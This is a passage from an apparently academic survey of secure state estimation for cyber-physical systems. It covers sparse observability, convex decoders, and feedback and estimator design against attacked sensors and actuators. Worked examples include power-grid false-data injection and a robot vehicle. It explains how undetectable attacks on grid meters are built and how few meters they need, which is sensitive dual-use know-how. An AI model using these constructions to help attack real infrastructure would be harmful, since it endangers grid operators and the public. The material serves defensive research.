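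Almost every system reaches this ceiling. A single unattacked sensor i determines x(0) after n steps if the n × n matrix with rows c_i, c_iA, …, c_iA^(n−1) is invertible. This matrix is invertible for the ring, so by the determinant argument for generic matrices it is invertible for almost all pairs (A, C). Every sensor then has a nonzero reading at some step for each nonzero z, so the union contains all p sensors.

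With a single snapshot of n unknowns from p sensors, a generic measurement matrix can correct only (p − n)/2 attacks, rounded down. Measuring over several time steps removes the dependence on n. Twenty sensors can't determine 25 unknowns from one snapshot even without an attacker, but measurements over 25 steps are typically enough to correct attacks on nine of the sensors.

The word "almost" matters in practice because engineers do not choose their systems at random. Many real systems contain parts that do not influence each other, which puts zeros in A. In the earlier example, with three sensors on one unknown and two on another, suppose the unknowns evolve independently. The second unknown then never affects the first three sensors, so the receiver cannot correct even one attack, however long it waits.

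### Sparse observability

In control theory, a system is observable if its readings determine the initial state when nobody falsifies them. Shoukry and Tabuada call a system s-sparse observable if it remains observable after any s sensors are removed. They prove that the receiver can recover the state when q sensors are attacked exactly when the system is 2q-sparse observable. This restates the union condition, because if at most 2q sensors respond to some nonzero state z, removing them leaves only sensors whose readings are the same for z as for zero.

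The restatement turns a condition on infinitely many vectors z into a finite list of tests, one for each set of 2q sensors. The list can still be long. With 20 sensors and q = 5, there are 184,756 sets of ten sensors to remove.

Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, interpret the condition as a property of an error-correcting code in which each sensor's history is one symbol. Let θ be the smallest number such that any θ honest sensors determine the state. Two different initial states can then share at most θ − 1 histories, so they differ in at least p − θ + 1, and some pair differs in exactly that many. As in any code, the receiver can correct fewer than half as many errors as this minimum distance. (Mishra and colleagues call such a system θ-sparse observable, so their number counts the sensors that remain, while Shoukry and Tabuada's counts those removed.)

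Their example has five sensors, two of them attacked, and θ = 2. Two initial states can then produce the same history at one sensor and different histories at the other four, so attacking two sensors is enough to make the states indistinguishable. On the ring, θ = 1, so no two initial states produce the same history at any sensor, and the same attack fails. The coding argument does not use linearity, so it also applies to nonlinear systems without noise.

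In *Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks*, Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha independently found the same condition for continuous-time systems. They require p > 2q and observability from every set of p − 2q sensors. In continuous time there is no minimum waiting period, because a noiseless reading over any interval, however short, also determines all its derivatives.

Chong and colleagues give an example with two state variables and three sensors on each. The first variable changes at a rate equal to the second plus a known input. They conclude that only one attack is correctable, but their theorem gives two. The second variable can be calculated from the slope of the first, and the other equation of motion allows the first to be calculated from measurements of the second. Any one uncorrupted sensor is therefore enough to determine both variables, so the system can correct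 two attacks, the maximum for six sensors.

### The convex decoder

The ℓ0 decoder for a changing system picks the initial state that disagrees with the fewest histories. To avoid searching over sets of sensors, Fawzi and colleagues replace this count with a sum of norms. Let y_i be the list of T readings received from sensor i. The ℓ1/ℓr decoder minimises

‖y_1 − h_1(x̂)‖_r + … + ‖y_p − h_p(x̂)‖_r,

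where ‖v‖_r = (Σ_t |v_t|^r)^(1/r) and r is greater than 1. With r = 2 this is the ordinary length of the list, and as r goes to infinity it becomes the largest absolute entry. The norm first combines all of a sensor's disagreements into one number. Adding these numbers without squaring them then limits the influence of any one sensor, as in the median. With r = 1, the decoder would add up all pT disagreements separately and make no use of the fact that the false readings come from the same few sensors.

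The decoder corrects q attacks exactly when, for every nonzero z and every set K of q sensors,

Σ_{i in K} ‖h_i(z)‖_r < Σ_{i not in K} ‖h_i(z)‖_r.

Only one line of the fixed-matrix proof changes. By the triangle inequality, moving the candidate by z can now shrink a term inside K by at most ‖h_i(z)‖_r, instead of |c_i·z|.

On the ring, all five histories contain the same five numbers in different orders, so their norms are equal. The condition then requires only that there be more sensors outside K than inside it, and the convex decoder corrects two attacks, the most any decoder can correct. In most systems the norms differ, and the convex decoder can fail with fewer than ⌈p/2 − 1⌉ attacked sensors, as it can with a Gaussian matrix.

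Fawzi and colleagues tested the decoder on random systems with n = 25 state variables and p = 20 sensors. They ran 200 trials for each number q of attacked sensors, with false values about 20 times the size of the state. The decoder recovered the state in every trial with q below 6, while the theoretical maximum for 20 sensors is q = 9.

Random attacks do not test the worst case. There are 15,504 ways to choose five sensors out of 20, and 200 trials cover at most 200 of them. More importantly, random false values are uncoordinated, and their large size does not make up for that. The proof of the condition suggests a more dangerous attack, in which all the attacked sensors report the histories h_i(z) that one false state would produce.

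### Checking eigenvectors instead of sets of sensors

A much quicker test works for many systems. An eigenvector of A is a nonzero vector v that A only rescales, so that Av = λv for some number λ, called its eigenvalue. If the state starts at v, the readings of sensor i are c_i·v, λ(c_i·v), λ²(c_i·v) and so on. When λ is not zero, these readings are therefore either all nonzero or all zero.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that if A has n distinct positive eigenvalues and T is at least n, it is enough to check that |supp(Cv)| > 2q for each of the n eigenvectors v. Any z is a sum of multiples of eigenvectors, and each eigenvector in the sum contributes a sequence with its own growth rate to a sensor's history. Sequences with different growth rates cannot cancel at every one of the n steps, so a sensor that responds to any eigenvector in the sum also responds to z. The union for z is therefore at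 least as large as the union for any one of those eigenvectors, so the smallest union belongs to an eigenvector.

Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *On the computational complexity of the secure state-reconstruction problem*, determine how far this shortcut extends. They prove that reconstructing the state under attack is NP-hard in general. If A is the identity matrix, the state never changes, and the problem is to find the sparsest attack vector that explains a single snapshot, which is already NP-hard. Checking sparse observability is coNP-complete. A "no" answer always has a short proof, namely a set of sensors whose removal makes the system unobservable, but nobody knows of a similarly short proof for every "yes" answer.

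The hard cases arise when an eigenvalue has several independent eigenvectors. Mao and colleagues split the state into parts, one for each eigenvalue, using on the order of pn³ operations. In their terms, a sensor can observe an eigenvalue if it responds to all of that eigenvalue's eigenvectors. The sensor's history alone then determines that part of the state. If at least 2q + 1 sensors can observe an eigenvalue, at least q + 1 of them are uncorrupted and give the same answer, so a majority vote recovers the part. When every eigenvalue has only one independent eigenvector, this condition is equivalent to 2q-sparse observability, so any state that can be recovered at all can be recovered in polynomial time.

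They illustrate this with four states, four sensors and one attack. The eigenvalues are 1, 2 and 3, and the eigenvalue 1 has two independent eigenvectors.

| Eigenvalue | Sensors that respond | Result with one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | all four, each sufficient alone | a majority vote recovers this part |
| 3 | only the first and fourth | if these two disagree, the receiver cannot tell which is honest |
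| 1 | all four, but any two are needed together | recoverable, but only by searching for a consistent set of sensors |

The part with eigenvalue 1 consists of two numbers that never change, and each sensor measures a fixed weighted sum of them. Recovering these numbers is therefore a fixed-matrix problem, even though the system as a whole changes. The search is trivial with four sensors but can grow exponentially with the number of sensors. Mao and colleagues add that a sensible attacker would target the part with eigenvalue 3.

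When each eigenvalue has one independent eigenvector, the convex approach can also reach the combinatorial limit. Li and Mo achieve this in *Low Complexity Secure State Estimation Design for Linear System with Non-derogatory Dynamics* by preprocessing the data, also assuming that A is invertible. They choose state coordinates so that each sensor's data either determine a given coordinate or do not depend on it. They then recombine each sensor's data so that the coordinates it determines all appear with weight one. In the ℓ1 condition, |z_j| then occurs once for every sensor that determines coordinate j. The condition holds if more than 2q sensors determine each coordinate, which is equivalent to 2q-sparse observability. Dividing two rows by √2 had a similar effect in the example of four fixed sensors. Li and Mo's estimator is for noisy systems, where it keeps the effect of the attack bounded.

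This changes how to read the simulation with 25 states, because random matrices almost surely have distinct eigenvalues and let each sensor determine the whole state on its own. In exact arithmetic, the receiver could compute 20 separate answers and take a majority vote, which would correct nine attacks. But reconstructing 25 unknowns from 25 successive readings of one sensor usually magnifies small numerical errors so much that the answers from unattacked sensors would no longer agree. The convex decoder avoids these separate reconstructions by combining all the sensors.

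For systems without this special structure, Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, describe a choice between brute-force search, which does not scale, and convex relaxations, which run in polynomial time but can return a wrong state. They propose using satisfiability modulo theories, which combines logical search with numerical checks, to examine fewer cases. Liu (2025) describes two algorithms by Shoukry and Tabuada as more efficient extensions of the original convex decoder. The algorithms replace general-purpose optimisation with a customised form of gradient descent, which cut computation time by an order of magnitude in Shoukry and Tabuada's simulations.

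### Making a system more resilient through feedback

An engineer who cannot add sensors may still be able to change the matrix A through feedback, which sets the system's inputs according to its current state. *Security for control systems under sensor and actuator attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that feedback can increase the number of correctable attacks.

In the example with three sensors on the first unknown and two on the second, suppose the first unknown halves at each step and the second stays constant. The eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only two sensors respond to (0, 1), so no attack is correctable. If a controller also adds 0.08(x_1 − x_2) to both unknowns at each step, the rows of A change from (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.58, −0.08) and (0.08, 0.92). The eigenvectors become (4, −1) and (1, −4), with eigenvalues 0.6 and 0.9. Neither eigenvector has a zero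 entry, so all five sensors respond to both, and two attacks are correctable after two steps.

The general result requires that every sensor measures something and that the system is controllable, meaning that its inputs can steer the state anywhere. Then, for any choice of n distinct positive eigenvalues, apart from a finite set of exceptions, there is a feedback law that produces them and raises the number of correctable attacks to ⌈p/2 − 1⌉.

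The exceptions are easy to explain when a single input acts on the state through a vector b. Moving an eigenvalue to a new value λ makes its eigenvector proportional to (λI − A)^(−1)b. Sensor i fails to respond to this eigenvector only if c_i·(λI − A)^(−1)b = 0. Multiplying by the determinant of λI − A turns this into a polynomial equation in λ of degree at most n − 1, so each sensor rules out at most n − 1 values of λ.

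The feedback loop must be safe from the attacker and have direct access to the state. The estimate can still be useful to someone outside the loop. Chang, Hu and Tomlin (2015), in *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of a drone whose autopilot uses wired sensors on board while a remote control centre receives measurements over a vulnerable radio link. Feedback on board makes it easier for the control centre to correct false measurements.

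Even when the count is at its maximum, small errors in readings from unattacked sensors can make the estimate inaccurate. In the example with two unknowns, a sensor on the first unknown reveals the second only through the coefficient −0.08, so an error of 0.1 in the sensor's second reading shifts the implied value of the second unknown by 1.25. Stronger coupling would reduce this effect but alter the system's behaviour more. Chang and colleagues face a similar trade-off when they take a controller tuned for good performance and move its eigenvalues slightly to make the system more resilient.

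### Attacked actuators

An attacker can also take over actuators, the devices that act on the system, such as motors and valves. Fawzi and colleagues include this case in their theory. The system becomes

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B(u(t) + w(t)),

where u(t) contains the commands that the receiver knows, the matrix B describes their effect on the state, and w(t) contains whatever the attacker adds. A false sensor reading misleads only the receiver, whereas a false command changes the state itself, and honest sensors report the changed state.

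Suppose the attacker controls at most q sensors and m actuators. The argument that splits a set of 2q sensors into two possible attacks also works for actuators. The receiver can recover the initial state if and only if, after any 2q sensors are removed, no signals on any 2m actuators can cancel the effect of any nonzero z on all the remaining readings. In later work, the corresponding property is called sparse strong observability, according to an abstract listed by CPS-VO, an online library for research on systems that combine computing and physical processes.

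Adding sensors of the same kind may not help against an attacked actuator. Suppose the state consists of a cart's position and speed, the speed is constant, and the attacker can change the position directly at each step. Uncorrupted position sensors, however many there are, give the same readings whether the cart moves one metre per step on its own or has zero speed and the attacker pushes it one metre per step. A single uncorrupted speed sensor is enough to distinguish the two cases, because it reads one metre per step in the first and zero in the second.

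### Stabilising a system under attack

Operators often need to estimate the state to control the system. If q attacks are correctable, a controller can work out the state from the first n steps, then apply an ordinary feedback law to drive it to zero. Fawzi and colleagues also ask whether, conversely, a controller that can stabilise the system under attack must have enough information to estimate the state.

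Stabilizing a system despite attacks on q sensors does not by itself imply that q attacks are correctable, because a stable system returns to zero even if the controller ignores every reading. The theorem of Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi therefore requires fast decay. It states that q attacks are correctable if, for every initial state and every attack on up to q sensors, the controller makes the state shrink at least as fast as a constant times α^t, where α is smaller than the absolute value of every eigenvalue of A.

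The proof is by contradiction. If q attacks were not correctable, two different initial states x_a and x_b, each with its own attack, could produce identical readings forever. The controller would receive the same data in both cases and apply the same inputs. These inputs would cancel when one state is subtracted from the other, so the difference would evolve as A^t(x_a − x_b). Since both states shrink at least as fast as α^t, their difference must too. But A cannot shrink any nonzero vector that fast, because α is smaller than the absolute value of every eigenvalue of A.

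The result holds for controllers of any form, including nonlinear ones. It appears in both the 2012 preprint and the 2014 journal version as a principle of separation between estimation and control, which means a designer can first build an estimator that withstands attacks and then attach a standard controller to it. If no eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in absolute value, every controller that achieves exponential decay is fast enough for the theorem to apply.

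When part of the system is stable, the same argument shows that any difference the receiver cannot detect must die out by itself. The system must so remain detectable after any 2q sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining readings reveal every part of the state that does not decay. *Attack-Resilient H2, H∞, and ℓ1 State Estimator* (2018) proves that this weaker condition is necessary for keeping the estimation error bounded under attack, and presents an estimator that keeps it bounded whenever the condition holds. A system with many stable parts may therefore need far fewer sensors to operate safely than to identify the attacked ones.

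### When the attacker moves between sensors

So far we have assumed that the attacked set K stays the same over time. Chang and colleagues object that an attacker who knows the defence relies on this assumption can switch sensors at every step. They cite a security study of traffic signals, which found that someone with access to the network at one point could send commands to any intersection. If an attacker falsifies one reading per step and eventually attacks every sensor, every sensor's history contains an error, and counting the false histories no longer identifies the true state.

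In the ring, suppose the initial numbers are 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. At each step only one sensor reads 4, and the attacker changes that reading to 0. The receiver gets only zeros, as it would if all five numbers were zero, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. The system can correct attacks on two fixed sensors, but it can't correct an attack on one sensor at a time if the attacker can switch sensors between steps.

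Chang and colleagues stack all pT readings into one long vector and apply the ordinary ℓ1 decoder. They replace the union with a sum and require, for every nonzero z,

|supp(Cz)| + |supp(CAz)| + … + |supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2qT.

On the ring, a vector z with one nonzero entry gives a sum of only T, so the condition fails even for q = 1. The sum condition is exact for an attacker who can spread qT false readings over the T steps in any way. If the attacker is limited to q readings at each step, a weaker condition is enough. For every nonzero z, more than 2q sensors must respond during at least one step. Attacks within the limit then cannot make two initial states that differ by z produce the same readings at that step.

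For a system whose eigenvalues are distinct and positive, Chang and colleagues prove that moving attacks do not lower the number that is correctable. If C has full rank and the system is observable, the same eigenvector test applies, given a long enough window. The reason is that a sum of n exponential sequences with different positive growth rates can be zero at no more than n − 1 steps, unless it is zero throughout. If every sensor responds to every eigenvector, each sensor therefore gives at least T − n + 1 nonzero readings for any z, and the sum condition holds once

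T > p(n − 1)/(p − 2q).

This result does not apply to the ring because the ring's eigenvalues are the fifth roots of 1. Four of these are complex, so a sensor's reading can be zero repeatedly.

For eight states, ten sensors and four attacks per step, the formula requires more than 35 steps, compared with eight for a fixed set. The receiver waits this long only once, because it can then drop the oldest readings as new ones arrive. But the theorem is based on the number of nonzero entries, so its guarantee is for an ℓ0 decoder. The ℓ1 program that Chang and colleagues run also needs the stacked matrix to satisfy the ℓ1 condition, which they do not check.

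They simulated such systems with an eight-step window and randomly placed attacks, running 500 trials for each total number of false readings. With suitably designed feedback, the decoder recovered the state in more than 80% of trials at every total below the limit of four per step, and in more than 90% when there were 12 sensors. The failures could come from the short window or from using ℓ1 instead of ℓ0, and the simulations do not separate the two causes.

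## An electric power network with attacked meters

Most of the simulations so far used random systems. In a power network, the layout of the lines determines the measurement matrix, and most of the matrix's entries are zero because each meter depends on only a few neighbouring points. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi tested their convex decoder on a model of such a network. Grid operators have long had their own method of estimating the network's state and screening out false readings.

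### How operators estimate the state of a grid

A transmission grid consists of lines and buses, which are the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The voltage at each bus alternates, and its phase angle measures how far it is ahead of or behind the voltages at other buses. The power flowing along a line is proportional to the sine of the difference between the phase angles at its two ends. This difference is usually small, so engineers often replace the sine with the difference itself. They also treat voltage magnitudes as known and ignore losses. These simplifications give the DC power flow model, a linear approximation of a nonlinear model in which voltage magnitudes are also unknown.

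In the linear model, the unknown vector x contains the phase angles. A flow meter measures a multiple of the difference between two angles. An injection meter measures the power that enters the grid at a bus, which equals the total flow leaving the bus along its lines. These measurements depend only on differences between angles, so the operator sets the angle of one bus to zero as a reference, which leaves 13 unknowns in a grid with 14 buses.

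There are more meters than unknowns, and the control centre combines their readings by weighted least squares:

x̂ = (CᵀWC)^(−1)CᵀWy,

where Cᵀ is the transpose of C and the diagonal matrix W weights each meter by the inverse of its error variance. Staff use the estimate to decide, for example, whether to raise the output of one generator in case another fails.

To find bad data, the control centre computes the residual y − Cx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain, and raises an alarm if its length exceeds a threshold. If the ordinary measurement errors are independent and normal, the squared length, measured in units of the noise, follows a chi-square distribution with p − n degrees of freedom. The operator can therefore choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate.

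### Attacks that pass the residual test

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, prove that an attack of the form e = Cz never changes the residual. Adding Cz to the readings moves the least-squares estimate from x̂ to x̂ + z, so the new residual is

y + Cz − C(x̂ + z) = y − Cx̂.

If the unaltered readings would have passed the test, the altered ones pass too, however large the attacker makes z. Replacing least squares with another estimator would not help, because no test based only on C and these readings can detect false data of the form Cz.

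In practice, this false data injection requires a well-informed attacker. Liu and colleagues point out that C changes with maintenance and outages, that usually only control centres know it, and that many meters are in guarded substations. Real power flow is also nonlinear, so a large z may trigger an alarm. But the test has to tolerate some noise, so an attacker who can't produce an exact Cz can hide a smaller error within that tolerance. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the estimate is bounded.

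The attacker may need to corrupt very few meters. Liu and colleagues simulated five standard test grids with between 9 and 300 buses and found an undetectable attack on four meters in each, including the largest, which has 1,122 meters. The attack works at a bus with only one line. Shifting that bus's angle changes only the flow readings at both ends of the line and the injection readings at the two buses it connects.

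### The security index

Some meters are harder to falsify undetected than others. *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks*, by Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson, defines the security index of meter k as the smallest number of nonzero entries in Cz among all z with c_k·z = 1. This is the minimum number of meters, including k, that an attacker must falsify to change reading k without affecting the residual.

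The example has four buses and five meters. Bus 1 is the reference, and x_2, x_3 and x_4 are the angles at the other buses. All line constants equal one.

| Meter | True reading | Security index | Meters falsified in a smallest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection at bus 1 | −x_2 − x_3 | 2 | this one and the flow from 1 to 3 |
| Flow from 1 to 2 | −x_2 | 3 | this one, the flow from 2 to 1 and the injection |
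| Flow from 2 to 1 | x_2 | 3 | this one, the flow from 1 to 2 and the injection |
| Flow from 2 to 4 | x_2 − x_4 | 1 | this one alone |
| Flow from 1 to 3 | −x_3 | 2 | this one and the injection |

Only the fourth meter depends on x_4, so the operator can't check its reading against any other. An attacker needs only two meters to falsify the injection meter's value, even though the least-squares estimate of that value uses four different readings.

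The smallest index in the grid equals d. A fixed matrix can detect up to d − 1 attacks and correct up to half that many, rounded down. Here d = 1, so even a single false reading can go unnoticed.

### Computing the index as a cut through the grid

*Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues, 2012) proves that computing the index is NP-hard in general, even for matrices from power grids, but easy when every flow and injection has a meter.

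Suppose the attacker divides the buses into two groups and shifts all the angles in one group by the same amount. The flow changes only on lines between the groups, and the injection changes only at buses where those lines end, so the attacker must falsify the meters at these places. Finding the division that requires falsifying the fewest meters is a version of the minimum cut problem, which asks for the set of lines with the smallest total weight whose removal separates two points. It differs only in that buses at the edge of the cut also have weights. Hendrickx and colleagues remove this difference by adding two points for each bus, after which standard fast algorithms apply.

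Hendrickx and colleagues prove that, in a fully metered grid, shifting the angles by many different amounts never lets an attacker corrupt fewer meters than the best two-group attack requires. Replacing such an attack with a two-group one may disturb additional injection meters, but for each of them the flow on a separate line returns to normal. The argument also works if every line has at least one flow meter and no bus has more than one injection meter.

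Their program computed all the indices of a 118-bus grid in 0.18 seconds and those of a Polish grid with 2,383 buses in 29 seconds. When only about half of the quantities in the 118-bus grid had meters, the cut method took 0.17 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for a general integer-programming method. In that case, the cut method gives only an upper bound on each index, so it can overstate how secure a meter is.

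The same reasoning gives d for the standard 14-bus grid, which has 20 lines. With one meter on each line and one at each bus, every cut crosses at least one line and touches at least two buses, so it affects at least three meters. Cutting off the bus that has only one line affects exactly three, so d = 3 and the 34 meters are enough to correct one attack. A generic matrix with 34 rows and 13 columns would be enough to correct ten. Adding a second flow meter to every line raises the total to 54 meters and d to 4, which is still enough to correct only one attack.

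### The 14-bus simulation

Fawzi and colleagues used the same 14-bus grid but modelled how it changes over time. The state has 10 entries, which are the rotor angle and frequency of each of the grid's five generators. The rotor is the rotating part of a generator, and the frequency is the rate at which its angle changes. The 35 sensors measure the injection at each of the 14 buses, the flow on each of the 20 lines, and the rotor angle of generator 1. In this model the readings depend on the rotor angles rather than on 13 freely varying bus angles, so the value d = 3 does not carry over.

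They used the ℓ1/ℓ∞ decoder, which adds up each sensor's largest disagreement. For each number q of attacked sensors, they ran 200 simulations with random initial states and random sets of attacked sensors. A run counted as a success if the decoder recovered the initial state exactly within 10 steps.

According to the paper's text, every run succeeded with up to 4 attacked sensors, and more than 90% succeeded with up to 12. But the figure caption gives these results for fewer than 4 and fewer than 12. For comparison, no system with 35 sensors can be guaranteed to correct attacks on more than 17 of them.

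### The sensor that the attacker could not touch

Fawzi and colleagues never attacked the rotor-angle sensor, because the state is not observable without it. The other 34 sensors measure power, which depends only on differences between angles. If all five rotor angles are 0.1 radians larger, none of those 34 readings changes at any step. An attacker who adds 0.1 to every reading of the rotor-angle sensor therefore produces the same data as a grid whose rotor angles are all 0.1 radians larger.

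So with the full set of 35 sensors, correction isn't guaranteed for even one attack. When z is a shift of all rotor angles, only one sensor responds, and correcting one attack requires more than two to respond. The receiver can't narrow the state down to a short list either, because the shift could be any size. Tan and colleagues note that if removing some set of s sensors makes a system unobservable, an attack on s sensors can leave infinitely many possible initial states.

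This failure would matter little to an operator who only needs the power flows, since a common shift doesn't affect them. The DC model avoids the problem by choosing a reference bus. Fawzi and colleagues require the decoder to find the absolute angles, so recovery depends on at least one sensor measuring an absolute angle.

Protecting a sensor weakens the requirement on the others. If the attacker cannot reach a set P of sensors, two initial states that differ by z can be confused only if they produce the same readings throughout P. The condition for correcting q attacks becomes:

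for every nonzero z that produces only zeros at the sensors in P, more than 2q of the other sensors respond.

In the earlier example with three sensors on one unknown and two on another, no attack is correctable. If one of the two sensors on the second unknown is protected, it determines that unknown by itself. Three sensors still measure the first unknown, so the receiver can correct an attack on any one of the other four sensors.

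In the 14-bus model, protecting the rotor-angle sensor rules out the common shift. The remaining z all leave the angle of generator 1 unchanged at every step. If no such z exists, 10 exact readings of this angle determine the whole state, and the receiver could ignore the other 34 sensors even if all of them were attacked. The exemption may therefore favor the defender heavily, at least in exact arithmetic.

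The decoder in the simulation had no information about which sensor was protected, so it treated all sensors alike. It is guaranteed to succeed for a given q if the ℓ1 condition holds for every set K of q sensors that excludes the protected one. A decoder with this information can do at least as well by requiring its estimate to match the protected sensor's readings exactly. The problem remains convex, and the ℓ1 condition then only has to hold for the z that produce zeros at the protected sensor.

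Protecting meters costs money, so operators want to know which ones to secure. In *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, Bi and Zhang (2013) look for the smallest set of protected meters that prevents undetected attacks on a chosen set of angles. They show that this is a variant of the Steiner tree problem, which asks for the minimum-weight network connecting given points. With flow meters, protecting one on each line along a path from the reference bus determines every angle on that path. The operator therefore needs a protected path to every bus whose angle is to be defended, and these paths can share lines.

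### Random attacks and chosen attacks

As with the random systems, 200 successes with four attacked sensors do not show that the decoder corrects every such attack. If 1.5% of random attacks defeated the decoder, all 200 runs would still succeed about one time in twenty. An attacker who knows the grid would look for the attacks that defeat the decoder.

Failures are more conclusive than successes because, numerical problems aside, a single failed run with q attacked sensors proves that the decoder can't guarantee recovery from q attacks within 10 steps. A success rate of just over 90% at q = 12 therefore rules out a guarantee against 12 attacks, though the decoder may still be useful against random faults.

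In experiments by Liu and colleagues, an attacker who could choose which meters to compromise needed far fewer than one given a random set. With random sets, an undetectable attack became reasonably likely only once the set contained between 30% and 70% of all meters. At 30%, the chance was about 10% in the 118-bus grid and 60% in the 300-bus grid. When the attacker could choose the meters, four were enough in both grids. These results concern detection with a single snapshot, so they don't show how often Fawzi and colleagues' decoder would fail against a chosen attack. But they show that tests with random sets can miss the weakest part of a grid.

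### Attacked generators

Fawzi and colleagues also let the attacker change the mechanical power supplied to some of the generators, which alters their frequencies. The decoder then estimates false sensor values and false generator inputs together by minimising the sum of the sensor terms plus λ times the sum of the generator terms. A smaller λ makes the decoder more likely to explain the measurements by false generator inputs instead of false sensor values. For the grid they used λ = 0.001, which puts only a small penalty on false generator inputs.

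They again ran 200 simulations for each combination of attacked sensors and generators. When few sensors were attacked, the decoder recovered the sequence of states, and the number of attacked generators made almost no difference. But in a random system with 15 states, 10 actuators and 10 sensors, each additional attacked actuator reduced the number of sensor attacks the decoder could tolerate.

The difference is probably because the grid has 35 sensors for only five rotor angles. The receiver can estimate the angles at each step mostly from that step's readings, without relying on the equations that the attacked generators violate. It can then estimate the frequencies from the change in the angles between steps. This also fits the one-step delay that Fawzi and colleagues had to allow, since the sensors do not measure frequency and the latest frequencies do not affect the readings until the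 next step.

Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the system is highly resilient to attacks on generators, but this applies only to estimating the state. The false inputs still disturb the real grid, even though the operator sees the disturbance correctly. The result may also depend on λ. For the random system, they found by trial that 10 was a suitable value, and they left open how to choose λ systematically. Ballotta and colleagues still describe the literature on actuator attacks as relatively limited in 2026, because such attacks change the system's behaviour as well as its readings.

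### Later tests on grids and other large systems

*Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (Gootzen and Chong, 2026) simulates a local grid with five customers, each of whom sends voltage readings to a monitoring centre at irregular intervals of up to one second. The attacker falsifies the readings from two of the five sensors, with errors equivalent to roughly 11 and up to 17 volts. The estimated voltages have a root-mean-square error of 0.0234 volts, on a supply of about 230 volts.

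The method runs 15 estimators in parallel, one for each group of three sensors and one for each single sensor. It selects the group of three whose estimate agrees best with those of its individual members. At least one group contains only unattacked sensors, and every group contains at least one, so a group estimate that agrees with those of all its members must be close to the true state.

Gootzen and Chong report only one attack scenario, but they prove an error bound that does not depend on the attack, provided the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. The proof assumes that the centre knows the customers' power use and generation from data the attacker has not altered. The number of estimators also grows quickly. The same construction would need more than 23 million for 35 sensors and four attacks, whereas the convex decoder solves a single optimisation problem.

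Tabatabaei, Gallo and Al-Dabbagh (2025), in *Secure state and output estimation for accommodation of false data injection attacks*, study large systems whose subsystems send one another measurements. The attacker falsifies the data on the links between them. In the most sophisticated version, the attacker simulates a copy of the neighbouring subsystem and adds its output to the true data, so the result looks like another plausible trajectory. This is the counterpart of a Cz attack for a system whose state changes over time.

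Neighbours also affect the receiving subsystem physically, which gives it information that the attacker does not control. The subsystem can estimate this effect from its own sensors and use the estimate to work out part or all of a neighbour's true state. Tabatabaei and colleagues give conditions under which the estimates converge to the true values and demonstrate the method in a simulation. Their guarantees depend on how the subsystems are connected and on trusted local sensors, whose role is similar to that of the protected rotor-angle sensor.

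## A ground vehicle with noisy and attacked sensors

The LandShark is an electric robot vehicle that measures its speed with a GPS receiver and two encoders, which track wheel rotation on each side. *Design and Implementation of Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pajic, Weimer and colleagues, 2017) describes a cruise controller for it, designed to hold a set speed even if an attacker controls one of the three sensors. Even without an attack, the GPS speed can be off by up to 0.4 metres per second (m/s) and each encoder's speed by up to 0.1 m/s, so all three readings may differ. If the unattacked sensors were exact, at least two readings would always match, and a majority vote would be enough.

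### Why exact recovery fails

With noise, the readings become

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t) + ε(t),

where ε(t) contains the ordinary errors of the sensors. Suppose for now that they are bounded, so that |ε_i(t)| ≤ α_i for a known tolerance α_i.

The unmodified ℓ0 decoder no longer works when the sensors are noisy. Suppose the vehicle moves at 1 m/s, the GPS reads 1.2, the left encoder reads 1.05, and an attacker sets the right encoder to 4. No two readings agree, so every candidate speed differs from at least two of them. A speed of 4 m/s differs from exactly two, so the decoder may return it.

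The remedy is to count a sensor as disagreeing only if its reading differs from the candidate by more than α_i. A speed of 1.1 m/s then agrees with the GPS and the left encoder, while 4 m/s agrees only with the right encoder.

The tolerance can also make it impossible to tell which sensor was attacked. Suppose the GPS reads 1.4 m/s, the right encoder 1.0 and the left encoder 1.8. The true speed could be 1.0, with the left encoder false, or 1.8, with the right encoder false. In either case the GPS is off by 0.4 m/s, the limit of its normal error. The readings fit both explanations equally well, so any single estimate is wrong by at least 0.4 m/s under one of them, and an estimator can at best guarantee a bound on its error.

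For the tolerant ℓ0 decoder, that bound follows from a counting argument. The true speed and the estimate each agree with at least two of the three sensors, so at least one sensor agrees with both. The two speeds are then at most 2α_i apart, which is 0.8 m/s if the shared sensor is the GPS and 0.2 m/s if it is an encoder. The example reaches 0.8 m/s because the decoder may return 1.0 m/s when the true speed is 1.8 m/s. The attacker therefore does best to falsify an encoder rather than the GPS, since the GPS's larger noise allows a larger error.

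The median of the three raw readings has a better guarantee here. As with the noisy thermometers, it stays within the range of the honest readings, so its error is at most 0.4 m/s, and the example shows that no estimator can guarantee a smaller error. But the median works only when all the sensors measure the same quantity.

### The estimator as a mixed-integer program

Pajic and colleagues apply the tolerant ℓ0 decoder to a window of T readings from each sensor. Their program is

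minimise γ_1 + … + γ_p

subject to |y_i(t) − c_i·A^t x̂ − e_i(t)| ≤ α_i(t) and |e_i(t)| ≤ Mγ_i for every sensor i and time t,

where each γ_i must be 0 or 1 and M is a large constant. If γ_i = 0, the second constraint forces e_i(t) to be zero throughout, so the estimate has to explain the sensor's whole history within the tolerance. If γ_i = 1, the program treats the sensor as attacked and ignores its history. On the vehicle, M can be the top speed, because the controller can discard any higher reading as false.

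This is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such programs are NP-hard in general, but with three sensors and at most one attack there are only four cases, so this one takes little computation to solve.

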